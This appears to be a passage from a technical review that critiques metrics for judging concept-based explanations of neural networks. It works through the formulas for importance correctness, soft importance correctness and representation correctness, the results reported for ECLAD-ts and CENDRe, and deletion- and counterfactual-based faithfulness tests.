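| Glass-fibre textiles | 6 | Punctures, broken threads and three binding patterns | Below 0.01 |
| Carbon-fibre textiles | 3 | Folds in two directions, and gaps with a score of 0.14 | Below 0.03 |
| Solar panels | 4 | Missing sections, broken panels, and foreign objects with a score of 0.28 | Below 0.04 |

All three tasks show a clear drop between the concepts an expert would recognise and the rest. This is encouraging, but the judgement relies on visual inspection and is open to the confirmation bias that IC was meant to avoid.

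The score for gaps in the carbon fibre, 0.14, is surprisingly low, given that gaps define one of the three classes and the network classified every test image correctly. A likely reason is that a gap between threads covers far fewer pixels than a fold, so its gradients add up to less.

We can estimate the effect on IC by accepting the experts' view and counting the three top concepts as aligned. The top concept scores 1.0 by definition. For carbon fibre, IC would be between 0.40 and 0.71, depending on the score of the other fold concept. For solar panels, it would be between 0.48 and 0.76. Most of the shortfall would come from low scores for features that decide a class, since the other concepts score almost zero.

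### What changes when the score keeps its signs

For ECLAD-ts, Holzapfel and colleagues adapted this score to time series. They sum the gradients over the time steps in a concept's mask, keeping each gradient's sign. They do this separately for each channel, such as the readings of one sensor, because two sensors can differ in importance at the same moment.

They kept the signs to distinguish concepts that make the network more certain from those that make it less certain. But signed gradients can cancel out, which can change IC a lot. Suppose a deciding pattern covers 10 time steps with a gradient of 0.2 each. The background covers 90 time steps, half with a gradient of 0.02 and half with −0.02. The pattern's total is 2 with or without signs. The background's total is 1.8 without signs and 0 with them. If these are the only two concepts, IC is 0.1 without signs and 1.0 with them.

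Cancellation helps here because the background's gradients are only noise. It would do harm if the network recognised the pattern by a rise followed by a fall. Five time steps might then have a gradient of 0.2 and the other five −0.2, so the total would be zero even though the pattern decides the class.

The sign of a score can also mislead. A gradient describes what happens when a value in the series goes up. If a network recognises a downward bump, raising the values flattens the bump and makes the network less certain. The concept would therefore get a negative score, which Holzapfel and colleagues interpret as a source of doubt, even though the bump makes the network confident. One of their datasets contains this kind of bump. Taking absolute values in the IC formula fixes the metric, but readers of the explanation would still see a negative score.

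### Nearly a controlled test

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ECLAD-ts on three synthetic datasets:

- SyntheticL2 has one channel. One class contains a short pattern on a background of square waves and noise, and the other contains only the background.
- SyntheticL4 also has one channel. An upward bump marks one class and a downward bump the other, on a noisy sine wave.
- SyntheticLm has two channels and three classes. The first class has a pattern in one channel, the second has a different pattern in the other channel, and the third has neither.

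They trained one-dimensional versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, along with InceptionTime, a network designed for time series. With ten random starting points, this gives 90 networks. All of them reached 100% accuracy on the validation data, which is necessary for the answer key to apply.

ECLAD-ts extracts concepts exactly as ECLAD does. On single-channel data, the masks are also the same, so only the importance score differs. For these two methods, this removes the main weakness of the image study.

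However, the comparison tests whether to keep the signs of the gradients and does not involve relative importance. Holzapfel and colleagues describe the score they modified as the one from the Industry 4.0 study, so their ECLAD baseline apparently used that version. They did not include ACE, so the results provide no evidence about TCAV either.

They give the results only as box plots. On syntheticL2, ECLAD-ts had the highest mean IC, but they describe mean IC as similar "across models", which could refer to the networks or to the explanation methods. ECLAD-ts also did best on syntheticL4. Keeping the signs therefore seems to raise IC, perhaps because background noise cancels out, but the gain on syntheticL2 was probably small.

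Even this gain is open to doubt, because the paper doesn't specify whether the software used absolute values to calculate IC. If it didn't, negative scores for unaligned concepts would increase IC. In the comparison with ECLAD, only ECLAD-ts could benefit from this, because ECLAD's scores are never negative.

The two datasets also differ in whether an uninterrupted background counts as a deciding feature. It does on syntheticL2, but only the bumps count on syntheticL4. In one ResNet-18 trained on syntheticL2, all four methods gave their top score to a concept related to the background, and Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the network mainly detects whether anything interrupts the background. An InceptionTime network trained on syntheticL4 had learned a similar shortcut and recognised backgrounds without the downward bump. For that network, a high score for the background would probably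 lower IC, even though it would describe the network accurately.

### Why ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION did badly

Holzapfel and colleagues tried ConceptSHAP with several starting points and numbers of concepts, but it produced no coherent importance scores under any settings they tried. They attribute this partly to redundancy. When several concepts carry the same information, ConceptSHAP can remove any one of them, retrain its additional network and still reach perfect accuracy, so each of these concepts appears worthless.

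This fully explains the problem only if the software always removes a single concept from the complete list. A proper Shapley value also counts the orders in which a concept comes first, so ten interchangeable concepts should each score 0.1.

The number of samples may be the bigger problem. Holzapfel and colleagues estimated the values with 20 iterations. If each iteration is one random order, each of ten interchangeable concepts has a 12% chance of never coming first and so scoring zero. With 20 interchangeable concepts, the chance is 36%, so about seven of them would score zero while another got the top score by chance. A different set of random orders would favour different concepts. The ECLAD study used 1,000 samples for ten concepts, which makes such accidents very unlikely.

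ConceptSHAP located the deciding features well in InceptionTime networks trained on syntheticL2, but for a trivial reason. Its masks often covered entire series from one class. In the class without a pattern, the uninterrupted background also fills the entire series, so the two masks match perfectly even though the concept doesn't pick out any particular part.

MultiVISION was unlikely to get a high IC because its importance score measures only how often a concept occurs in a class. Holzapfel and colleagues adapted this score from one of MultiVISION's existing measures. A background that appears in every series would get the maximum score, whether or not the network uses it.

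### Several channels and real recordings

On syntheticLm, ECLAD-ts was the only method with aligned concepts, so its lead in IC there is due more to its masks than to its importance scores. In a DenseNet-121, ECLAD found the same two patterns at the right times but could not assign them to a channel, so its masks covered both channels and half of each mask was in the wrong place.

Holzapfel and colleagues also claim better importance correctness on real data, but they present only individual examples, without IC values. One dataset, GunPoint, records the hand movements of actors who draw and point a prop gun or make the same motion without it. Earlier research had found that an extra lift on the way up and an overshoot on the way down distinguish the two cases. ECLAD and ECLAD-ts both extracted concepts for these movements from an InceptionTime network with 96.6% accuracy, while the masks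 of ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION were too broad to interpret.

The other dataset contains force measurements from a metal press. Experts consider the beginning and end of the slopes before a dip in the middle most informative. ECLAD-ts gave a very high score to the slopes typical of one class. In a series that the network had misclassified, the concept masks suggested that it had mistaken a slope of one class for a slope of the other. An engineer could use this to look for similar series in the training data without knowing whether the importance scores are exactly right.

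## Does a graded score work better than a cut-off?

A graded score removes the threshold, but the published version has a larger problem, which is that an explanation can score highly by giving importance to irrelevant background. In *CENDRe* (July 2026), Holzapfel and colleagues replaced importance correctness (IC) with soft importance correctness (sIC), which weights each concept's importance by how well its mask matches a primitive. They made the change because IC depends on the alignment threshold, but they give no figures for how much this had affected earlier results. Irrelevant background can raise sIC because their benchmark also counts the absence of a shape as a primitive.

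### Alignment as a share of the mask

sIC measures alignment with Relevance Mass Accuracy (RMA), the share of a concept's mask that lies inside a primitive:

RMA = (sum of the mask's values inside the primitive) / (sum of all the mask's values)

If a mask has values of 1, 1 and 0.5 at three time steps, and only the first two steps belong to the primitive, RMA is 2/2.5 = 0.8.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced RMA in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* to test heatmaps of single predictions. They gave a network computer-generated pictures with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" and measured what share of the heatmap's total fell on that sphere. RMA works on graded heatmaps without turning them into 0s and 1s. It also doesn't require the heatmap to cover the whole object, since a network may need only part of it.

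These advantages carry over to concepts, but RMA does not capture how far a concept is from the target, which the original distance was designed to do. In the earlier example, the letter was on pixels 3 to 5 of a 30-pixel strip. A concept on pixels 6 to 8, right beside the letter, and a concept on pixels 20 to 22 both have an RMA of 0, although their distances were 12 and 96. A halo that surrounds the letter without touching it also has an RMA of 0, even if it is the network's response to the letter.

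RMA also penalises a concept only for covering pixels outside the letter, not for missing part of the letter. A concept that covers the entire strip gets 0.1, because only three of its 30 pixels lie on the letter, while one that covers a single pixel of the letter gets a perfect 1.

### From alignment to sRC and sIC

The alignment *A<sub>p,k</sub>* between a primitive *p* and a concept *k* is the average RMA over all inputs. With one channel, the two metrics are:

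sRC = (1/*n<sub>p</sub>*) × Σ<sub>*p*</sub> max<sub>*k*</sub> *A<sub>p,k</sub>*

sIC = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (max<sub>*p*</sub> *A<sub>p,k</sub>*) × *I<sub>k</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*I<sub>k</sub>*|

Soft representation correctness (sRC) finds the best-aligned concept for each of the *n<sub>p</sub>* primitives and averages the alignments. Missing a primitive therefore lowers a method's score, which was not guaranteed under the original representation correctness. sIC finds the best-aligned primitive for each concept and averages the alignments, weighted by the concepts' importance scores.

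The table returns to the three concepts whose IC was 0.85 or 0.5, depending on the threshold. It gives their alignments for a single strip, both with the letter and with everything outside it:

| Concept's pixels | Importance | Alignment with letter | Alignment with "no letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 to 22 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

If the letter is the only primitive, sIC is (1.0 × 0.67)/2.0 = 0.33 and sRC is 0.67. Neither score needs a threshold. If the first concept moves one pixel to the left, it covers the letter exactly and sIC rises to 0.5. On a long time series, where one step is a small part of a shape, the score would change much more gradually. The graded score works as intended for this purpose.

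### How CENDRe scores a concept

CENDRe clusters activations like ECLAD-ts, but it makes its masks from gradients. It measures how close the activations are to a concept's cluster centres compared with the other concepts' centres. It calculates the gradient of this value with respect to the input at each time step and keeps the positive part. The mask is strongest where a higher input value would make the concept more clearly present.

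To score the concept, CENDRe multiplies the mask by the gradient of a class score at every time step and adds up the products. If the mask has values of 1 and 0.5 at two steps, and the gradients are 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.4. The gradients keep their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel out within a concept, as they do in ECLAD-ts. CENDRe averages the sums over the series that contain the concept. It then scales the class scores and combines them, as described earlier, into a final score that is never negative.

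Holzapfel and colleagues tested three ways of forming the concepts. The k-means variant uses a fixed number of clusters. The other two start with 50 small clusters and merge them automatically. One uses the grouping with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. The other uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and can discard the remaining clusters as noise.

### The results on shapes

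The main benchmark, SyntheticLocal, has nine datasets built from squares, triangles and half-circles on a noisy wave. In three datasets, each class has its own shape. In another three, one class has a shape and the other has none. In the last three, one class has either of two shapes and the other has none. Every dataset contains 1,000 series of 400 time steps, and each shape is 40 steps long.

Holzapfel and colleagues trained one-dimensional versions of InceptionTime, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on each dataset with 11 random starting points, which gives 297 networks. These are the averages:

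| Method | sRC | sIC |
|---|---|---|
| CENDRe (HDBSCAN) | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| CENDRe (silhouette) | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |
| CENDRe (k-means) | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |

CENDRe with HDBSCAN had the highest sIC on all nine datasets, and ECLAD-ts had the highest sRC on all nine. Of the 78 tests comparing pairs of methods, including those on frequency data, 65 showed a significant difference at the 1% level after correction for multiple testing.

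The main text of the paper describes MultiVISION as weak on both metrics, but the appendix contradicts this for sIC. There, MultiVISION ranks third and averages higher than ECLAD-ts on every dataset, though by only 0.002 on one. The appendix later describes MultiVISION as mid-field on sIC.

HDBSCAN's average leaves out 11 networks for which it returned no concepts. Counting them as zero would lower the average from 0.858 to about 0.83, which would still be the highest. Its dependence on the number of small clusters is a more serious problem. When Holzapfel and colleagues varied this number between 11 and 3,200 on two of the shape datasets, HDBSCAN's sIC collapsed above a few hundred. The silhouette variant was much more stable, which supports their decision to make it the default.

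### How much of the lead comes from the importance score?

All three CENDRe variants use the same kind of mask and the same importance score, so the difference of 0.134 between the silhouette and k-means variants must come from how they group the activations and how many concepts they return. The k-means variant clusters activations in the same way as ECLAD-ts and leads it by only 0.102. So more than half of the default method's lead over ECLAD-ts comes from its choice of concepts. The rest comes from the masks and the importance score, whose effects the experiment cannot separate.

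The way settings were chosen may have widened the gap. For k-means, ECLAD-ts and MultiVISION, Holzapfel and colleagues reported results at the number of concepts that gave the best sRC, which does not necessarily give a good sIC. They did not choose the number this way for the automatic variants.

They suggest this selection as one reason why the automatic variants have a lower sRC. They also suggest that networks use only part of a shape, such as its corners, and that CENDRe marks just this part while ECLAD-ts marks the whole shape. The second explanation does not fit the formula, because RMA does not penalise a mask for covering only part of a primitive. A mask confined to the corners of a square would get a perfect score. CENDRe's sRC must be lower either because some of its masks extend beyond the primitives or, depending on how the average is calculated, because its concepts are missing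 from some series.

### Equal scores no longer give zero

The following analysis of the formula does not come from the CENDRe paper. If a method gives all concepts the same importance, sIC equals the average alignment of the concepts, whereas IC would be zero. If a method assigns its scores at random, sIC has the same average alignment as its expected value.

sIC mixes the quality of the masks with that of the importance scores, although sRC already measures the masks. Suppose one method has neat masks, with an alignment of 0.9 for every concept, and gives every concept the same importance. Its sIC is 0.9. Another method has cruder masks and two concepts, one with an alignment of 0.6 and an importance of 1.0, the other with an alignment of 0.1 and an importance of 0. Its sIC is only 0.6, although its scores could hardly be better.

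One remedy is to subtract the average alignment, which puts the chance level back at zero. In the strip example with the letter as the only primitive, the average alignment is 0.22, so the corrected sIC would be 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11. We can't calculate corrected values from the published tables because they don't contain the average alignment. sRC can't replace it, because sRC uses only the best concept for each primitive.

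### Background as a correct answer

Holzapfel and colleagues treat the absence of each shape as a primitive because a network can learn to recognise "no square" as easily as "square". The concern is reasonable, since they had found a network that relied on uninterrupted background in the ECLAD-ts study. In that study, however, they counted the background as a deciding feature only in series without the pattern. In *CENDRe*, the mask for "no square" covers every part of a series where there is no square, including 360 of the 400 steps in a series that does contain one.

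Arras and colleagues, by contrast, left the background out of even their broadest mask, which covered all the objects in a picture. They used this mask only as a weak sanity check, because it couldn't show whether a heatmap had highlighted the right object.

In the strip example, adding "no letter" as a primitive raises sIC from 0.33 to (0.67 + 0.9 + 0.1)/2.0 = 0.83. If we then swap the scores so that the distant background concept has 1.0 and the concept on the letter has 0.1, sIC rises to 0.98, even though the explanation is now clearly worse at showing which pixels contain the letter.

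The plus sign in AB would cause the same problem. It never lies on a letter, so a concept that covers it in every image would align perfectly with "no A". An explanation that gave the plus sign an importance of 1.0 and both letters 0 would have a perfect sIC, though the original metric counts this as a mistake.

A method can get a high sIC from concepts that locate nothing. Suppose a concept's mask is spread evenly over all 400 steps of every series, and half of the series contain a square. In those series 90% of the mask lies outside the square, and in the rest all of it does, so the concept's alignment with "no square" is 0.95. A method that returned only such concepts would have an sIC of 0.95, whatever positive importance it gave them. The highest average for any real method on any dataset in the benchmark is 0.884.

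sRC is less affected because it also requires a concept for the square itself. The same flat mask would have an sRC of about 0.5. MultiVISION's average of 0.525 is close to this, which agrees with the lack of any recognisable pattern in its masks. Its sIC of 0.722 looks much better only because sIC doesn't require any concept to find the shapes.

MultiVISION may have another advantage if the CENDRe comparison used the same frequency-based importance score as the ECLAD-ts study. Background that occurs in every series would then have high importance and high alignment with "no square".

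Subtracting the average alignment would not fix this. It would remove the advantage of neat masks, but a concept on the plus sign would still count as better aligned than a slightly blurred concept on a letter.

### The printed formula does not match the published values

A perfect detector of the square can score lower than the flat mask. In the half of the series that contain a square, its mask lies entirely inside the square, so its RMA is 1. In the other half, its mask is empty and RMA is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. If these series count as zero, the detector's alignment is 0.5, compared with 0.95 for the flat mask.

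The published results suggest the software used a different rule. If empty masks count as zero, no concept can have an alignment above 0.5 with "square" or above 1 with "no square". The highest possible sRC is therefore (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for a dataset with one shape and nothing. When one class contains either of two shapes, each shape occurs in only about a quarter of the series, and the limit is about (0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.625.

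| Type of dataset | Highest possible sRC | Published averages for ECLAD-ts |
|---|---|---|
| One shape or nothing | 0.75 | 0.813 to 0.838 |
| Either of two shapes or nothing | 0.625 | 0.701 to 0.705 |

ECLAD-ts exceeds the limit for sRC on all six datasets, so the printed formula, which averages over all inputs and counts empty masks as zero, cannot have produced these values. The software may have averaged each primitive's alignment only over the series that contain it. The perfect detector would then have an alignment of 1, and the limit for sRC would also be 1. Holzapfel and colleagues link to their code, where the rule can be checked.

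The flat mask scores 0.95 whichever rule is used, because neither the flat mask nor "no square" is ever empty. Even under the more favourable rule, a perfect detector would score only 0.05 higher than a mask that locates nothing.

### Frequencies, channels and confounders

CENDRe can also show which frequencies a concept depends on. Holzapfel and colleagues tested this on six datasets in which each class has its own narrow frequency band. The other methods can't produce frequency masks, so the comparison includes only the three CENDRe variants:

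| CENDRe variant | sRC | sIC |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.510 | 0.792 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.511 | 0.791 |
| k-means | 0.571 | 0.701 |

The silhouette variant has the same sIC here as on the shapes, and Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that its frequency concepts track what the network relies on equally well. But a band covers only about six of the 201 frequencies in a mask, so a mask spread evenly over all frequencies would have an alignment of more than 0.98 with the absence of a band. A high sIC is therefore even easier to achieve here than with shapes.

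The same flat mask would have an sRC of about 0.5, almost as high as the silhouette variant's 0.510. But the published examples show concepts with clear peaks in the right bands, which a flat mask would not have. These examples are better evidence that CENDRe can locate frequencies than the averages are, although they come from only a few networks.

Three of the six datasets add a third band to half of the series in each class as a confounder, meaning a prominent feature that carries no information about the label. With the silhouette variant, sIC was between 0.02 and 0.03 lower on these datasets than on the corresponding ones without the third band. This small drop is not reassuring, because the metric can count a concept on the third band as well aligned. The band lies entirely in the region where both deciding bands are absent.

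Another six datasets add a confounding shape to time series, sometimes more often in one class than the other. Holzapfel and colleagues expected methods that relied on this shape to score worse when it was more common in one class. But a concept on a confounding triangle lies entirely inside the area that counts as "no square". If empty masks count as zero and the triangle occurs in half of the series, this concept has an alignment of 0.5, the same as a perfect detector of the square.

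Six more datasets have two channels. In three of them, each shape always appears in the same channel, to test whether a method assigns concepts to the right channel. sIC is also a poor test here, because if a square only occurs in channel 1, the primitive "no square" fills all of channel 2, and a concept wrongly placed there lies entirely inside that primitive.

On both of these benchmarks, the silhouette and HDBSCAN variants again had a slightly lower sRC and a noticeably higher sIC than ECLAD-ts, while the k-means variant was similar to ECLAD-ts on both metrics. These results come from three random starting points instead of 11, and the paper presents them only as box plots. HDBSCAN returned no concepts in five of the 54 runs with confounding shapes, and its results exclude these runs.

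### Did negative scores count against ECLAD-ts?

In the printed formula for sIC, the denominator uses absolute values but the numerator does not. If the software followed this formula exactly, the negative scores that ECLAD-ts can produce would have lowered its sIC, even for concepts in the right place. This could not have happened to the other methods in the comparison, because CENDRe's scores are never negative and neither are frequencies of occurrence.

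Suppose two concepts both have an alignment of 0.9, and their importance scores are 1.0 and −0.8. The sIC is 0.9 with absolute values of the importance scores, but (0.9 − 0.72)/1.8 = 0.1 with signed values.

Holzapfel and colleagues state that sIC lies between 0 and 1, but this is guaranteed only if the scores in the numerator are not negative. They explain how they combine CENDRe's scores for several classes into one non-negative number. ECLAD-ts has a single score instead of one for each class, and they don't say whether they took its absolute value.

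The published values don't settle the question. On the dataset with squares or nothing, ECLAD-ts had an average sIC of 0.466, despite an sRC of 0.813. Its results also varied more between networks than those of the automatic CENDRe variants, with standard deviations of up to 0.305 compared with 0.140. Negative scores could explain both results, but so could important concepts that occur in only a few series. Holzapfel and colleagues attribute the low sIC to ECLAD-ts's broad masks and to choosing the number of concepts by sRC. Recalculating sIC with absolute values would show how much of the gap between 0.556 and CENDRe's results is due to the scores' signs.

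## Does a high score show that the explanation is true of the model?

A high importance correctness (IC) does not by itself show this. It shows that an explanation agrees with the design of the dataset, which is only indirect evidence about the network. The argument for treating it as evidence about the network goes like this:

1. The label depends only on known primitives.
2. A network that labels the data accurately uses those primitives.
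3. A faithful explanation, meaning one that correctly describes what the network does, therefore gives high scores to the concepts on those primitives and low scores to all others.

Researchers who build their own data can make the label depend only on the primitives they chose. But accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses all of them, since a network can classify AB perfectly by detecting only the B. Holzapfel and colleagues warn in the ECLAD-ts paper that primitives are not equivalent to a ground truth, because a network can reach perfect accuracy using only some of the features, which is a form of shortcut learning.

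If a network detects only the B, a faithful explanation must give the A a low score, but IC counts that low score as an error.

### The highest score a faithful explanation can get

Suppose an explanation contains *n* aligned concepts, and the network uses *m* of them equally and nothing else. A faithful explanation gives the same score *s* to each of the *m* concepts and zero to the rest. The aligned average is then *ms*/*n*, the unaligned average is 0 and the largest score is *s*, so

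IC = (*ms*/*n*) / *s* = *m*/*n*

If the network relies on some of the *m* concepts more than others, the average falls and so does IC. A faithful explanation of such a network can therefore score at most *m*/*n*.

Unfaithful explanations can score higher than faithful ones. The next table gives invented scores for six concepts, four aligned and two unaligned. The network uses the first two aligned concepts equally and ignores the rest.

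| Explanation | Aligned concepts | Unaligned concepts | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| One unused letter also scores high | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| All letters score high | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Used and unused letters swapped | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| All letters and a piece of background score high | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |

The explanation with the swapped letters has four wrong scores out of six and the last explanation has three, yet both tie with the faithful one.

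The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. Holzapfel and colleagues give *N* − 1 as the minimum number of primitives for *N* classes. If a network relies equally on at least that many, a faithful explanation with one concept per primitive gets an IC of at least (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. An IC of 0.6 could therefore come from a faithful explanation on a two-class dataset such as AB, but would point to an error with ten classes.

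This minimum is only a rule of thumb. A network could separate four letters with two concepts, "round" and "green", if one letter is both, one is only round, one is only green, and one is neither. The minimum can also be much lower when classes contain several letters. In isA, for example, a network can take the shortcut of detecting only the A. If a method extracted all eight letters and the answer key counted them all as important, a faithful explanation would score 1/8, or about 0.13.

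The value of *n* also depends on the extraction method, because *n* counts the aligned concepts in the list, not the primitives in the data. If a method fails to extract the A from a network that uses only the B, its list has one aligned concept and its IC can be 1. A method that extracts both letters and correctly scores the A at zero gets 0.5, even though its explanation contains more true information about the network.

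### Perfect accuracy from the background

The ECLAD-ts study seems to provide a real example. According to Holzapfel and colleagues, its ResNet-18 reached perfect accuracy mostly by detecting whether anything interrupts the background.

They drew this conclusion from importance scores, so it isn't independent evidence that the scores are right. If the scores were wrong, the network might have relied on the inserted pattern after all. The agreement of all four explanation methods is weaker support than it sounds. ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION found little except background, so they had hardly anything else to rank first. ECLAD and ECLAD-ts share their concepts and use similar gradient scores, so they could easily make the same mistake.

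It would be more convincing to test the network directly by inserting a pattern it has never seen into a syntheticL2 series that contains only background. The network's prediction should change if it has learned to detect interruptions, but not if it has learned to detect the dataset's own pattern.

In syntheticL4, where the direction of a bump decides the class, they could present a series without any bump. A network that detects only downward bumps would classify it as upward, and one that detects only upward bumps would classify it as downward. Neither experiment needs an importance score, but in both the new series differ from anything in the training data, and this difference could also affect the network's output.

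### What balanced data and many networks cannot fix

Posada-Moreno and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that they used simple tasks with balanced irrelevant features and repeated everything with many networks. They also expect IC to fall below 1 when correlated features lead to shortcut learning.

Balancing prevents a network from using accidental cues to guess the label, as it could if the plus sign were more common in class A. But balancing cannot make the letters independent of each other, because the presence of one letter and the absence of the other define the classes.

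Training more networks reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. Suppose 60% of networks use both letters equally and 40% use only one. A perfectly faithful method that always extracts both letters would have an average IC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A method that gives both letters full importance in every network would average 1.0. The less faithful method would score higher, and adding networks would only make us more certain of that ranking.

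Posada-Moreno and colleagues are right to expect values below 1, but they have no way to tell how far below 1 the values should be. An IC of 0.8 could result from shortcuts in the networks or from errors in the scores. Finding out which requires changing the input or the activations and seeing how each network responds.

### Removing concepts from images

The earliest of these checks, which Ghorbani and colleagues applied to ACE, removes the top concepts from photographs. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, used it to compare importance scores. They extracted concepts from 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in the same way as ACE and tested an Inception-V3 network. They blanked out the segments of each concept in turn, starting with the most important, and measured the network's accuracy after each step. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts in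 order of importance.

CONE-SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each image segment from its effect in combination with neighbouring and similar segments. Occlusion, a simpler method, measures how much the class score drops when a single segment is removed.

| Importance method | Accuracy without the top concept | Without the top five | With only the top concept | With only the top five | Correlation with the effect of removal |
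|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, which uses TCAV | 61.0% | 17.9% | 11.6% | 48.6% | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 34.6% | 8.4% | 44.4% | 61.4% | 0.92 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2% | 4.7% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 0.95 |

The last column compares the scores of the top five concepts with the drop in the network's output when each one is removed. TCAV does much worse than the other two methods on every measure. Occlusion almost matches CONE-SHAP when only the top concept is missing, so most of the improvement over TCAV comes from measuring the effect of removal rather than from the more complicated Shapley calculation.

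However, this test favours occlusion and CONE-SHAP, because both calculate their scores by blanking out segments, as the test does. If a network responds strongly to any hole near the centre of a photograph, these methods will give high scores to whatever was there, and those scores will hold up on the test. TCAV lacks this advantage, so how far it falls behind depends partly on its quality and partly on the choice of test.

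### Removing concepts from the activations

Fel and colleagues avoided holes in the image by removing concepts inside the network. They approximate the activations as a weighted sum of concept directions, set a concept's weight to zero and let the remaining layers calculate the class score. They use this in three tests:

- C-Deletion removes concepts from the most important downwards. The faster the class score falls, the better the importance scores.
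- C-Insertion starts with no concepts and adds them back. Here a fast rise is better.
- C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and measures how well their importance correlates with the change in output.

Four importance methods provably achieve the best possible result on all three tests if the concepts come from the network's penultimate layer. One of them multiplies each concept's gradient by the concept's weight in the sum. All four are optimal because only a linear step remains after that layer, so each concept adds a separate amount to the class score.

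Suppose one concept has a weight of 3 and raises the class score by 0.5 per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.5 and raises it by 2 per unit. The first adds 1.5 to the score and the second adds 1. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives exactly these values. The gradients alone, 0.5 and 2, would rank the concepts in the wrong order. Fel and colleagues describe TCAV as using this plain gradient, although the TCAV score counts only the gradient's sign.

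ECLAD's scores start from a similar product, but the proof does not extend to relative importance, which combines several layers and compares classes.

The tests apply to an approximation of the network's activations, and that approximation can be poor. On the last layer of a ResNet50, the extraction method that Fel and colleagues prefer had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect. Any information the concepts fail to capture is missing before any concept is deleted. If the network relies on some of that missing information, the importance scores can pass all three tests and still give an incomplete account of the original prediction.

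*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) describes a similar test for a language model's hidden state, meaning the activations in one of its layers. The user changes a concept in the hidden state and measures the difference in the output. The user can either move the state slightly in the direction that increases the concept fastest or remove all information about the concept, which is called ablation.

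A small nudge keeps the activations realistic, but like gradients, it can miss a concept when the output has stopped responding to small changes. Ablation can reveal such a concept, but it may produce activations that no real text would cause. It can also damage other concepts. If we removed everything along the "sink" direction that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in an image network, the similar "toilet" direction would lose about 10% of its length, and some of the change in output would be unrelated to sinks.

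### Replacing concepts with realistic alternatives

Generative models can now rewrite a text or edit a picture instead of leaving a gap. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to rewrite texts and an image generator to edit pictures. On average, 96.8% of the generated samples contained the requested concepts.

This makes unnatural inputs less of a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that everything else stayed the same. If an image generator removes a basketball and also changes the players' posture, we can't attribute the whole change in the class score to the ball. The text experiments also used the same model, GPT-4o, to define the concepts and to check the results, so both steps could have missed the same subtle differences.

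*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to the explanations that language models give for their answers. A second language model rewrites a question to change one concept, and the change in the answers shows how much that concept matters. The study compares this effect with how often the explanations mention the concept. For one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had a relatively large effect on the answers of both models tested, but their explanations often left it out.

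The method assumes that each concept can change independently of the others. This is doubtful for medical cases, because a confused patient might have different symptoms from an alert patient with the same injury. Changing only the mental state could produce a case that makes no medical sense.

Causal benchmarks provide many such pairs of texts, so researchers can compare importance scores with measured effects. CEBaB (2022) uses restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a structural causal model, a set of explicit rules for how concepts influence one another. When researchers change one concept, the rules also change the concepts that depend on it, and a language model then writes the corresponding text. The reference effect is the difference between the outputs of the model being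 explained for the two texts.

They tested a wide range of explanation methods on five models and found substantial room for improvement. The methods explain language models, so we can't infer from these results how well ECLAD or ACE would do on images. But the results show that current importance methods can be quite inaccurate when judged against the model's own responses.

Toker and colleagues also found that proprietary language models were much less sensitive to changes in demographic concepts, probably because of measures their developers took after the main training. The same change to a text can therefore have a large effect on one model and a small effect on another. An answer key based only on the texts would give both models the same reference scores.

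The reference effects also depend on the chosen rules. Suppose that, under these rules, more education leads to a better job. Changing an applicant's education then changes the job as well, and the reference effect includes the influence of both changes. A method that correctly measures only the direct influence of education would seem to underestimate education's effect.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) replaces the values of a network's concepts with those from matched real examples, rather than setting them to zero, and calculates what fraction of the effect on the output passes through each concept. In a faithful network, almost none of it should pass through inactive concepts. The study also adds a placebo concept to see how the network handles one that should not matter. In CCW-Net, the network design the paper proposes, more of the effect passed through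 active concepts than in earlier designs.

Using real values has an advantage over deletion because each replacement is a value the network produces in practice. But the method depends on finding good matches. It also requires a network with a designated place for every concept, so applying it to concepts that ECLAD finds after training would take extra work.

### Comparing importance with human annotations

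Some newer metrics still compare importance scores with what people expect. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) propose a concept global importance metric, which is calculated without changing the network or its inputs. They studied a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which calculates the strength of named concepts from an existing network's activations and then classifies the image from these values alone. Their model used 112 concepts, such as "black eye colour", to identify 200 bird species.

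Each concept has one weight for every species, and the metric measures the cosine similarity between these weights and the annotators' values for the same concept. The similarity is −1 if the two lists of numbers are exactly opposed. Many concepts had low or negative similarities, and black eye colour had −0.63. In a separate check, the concept that contributed most to a prediction was present in only about 55% of the correctly classified images.

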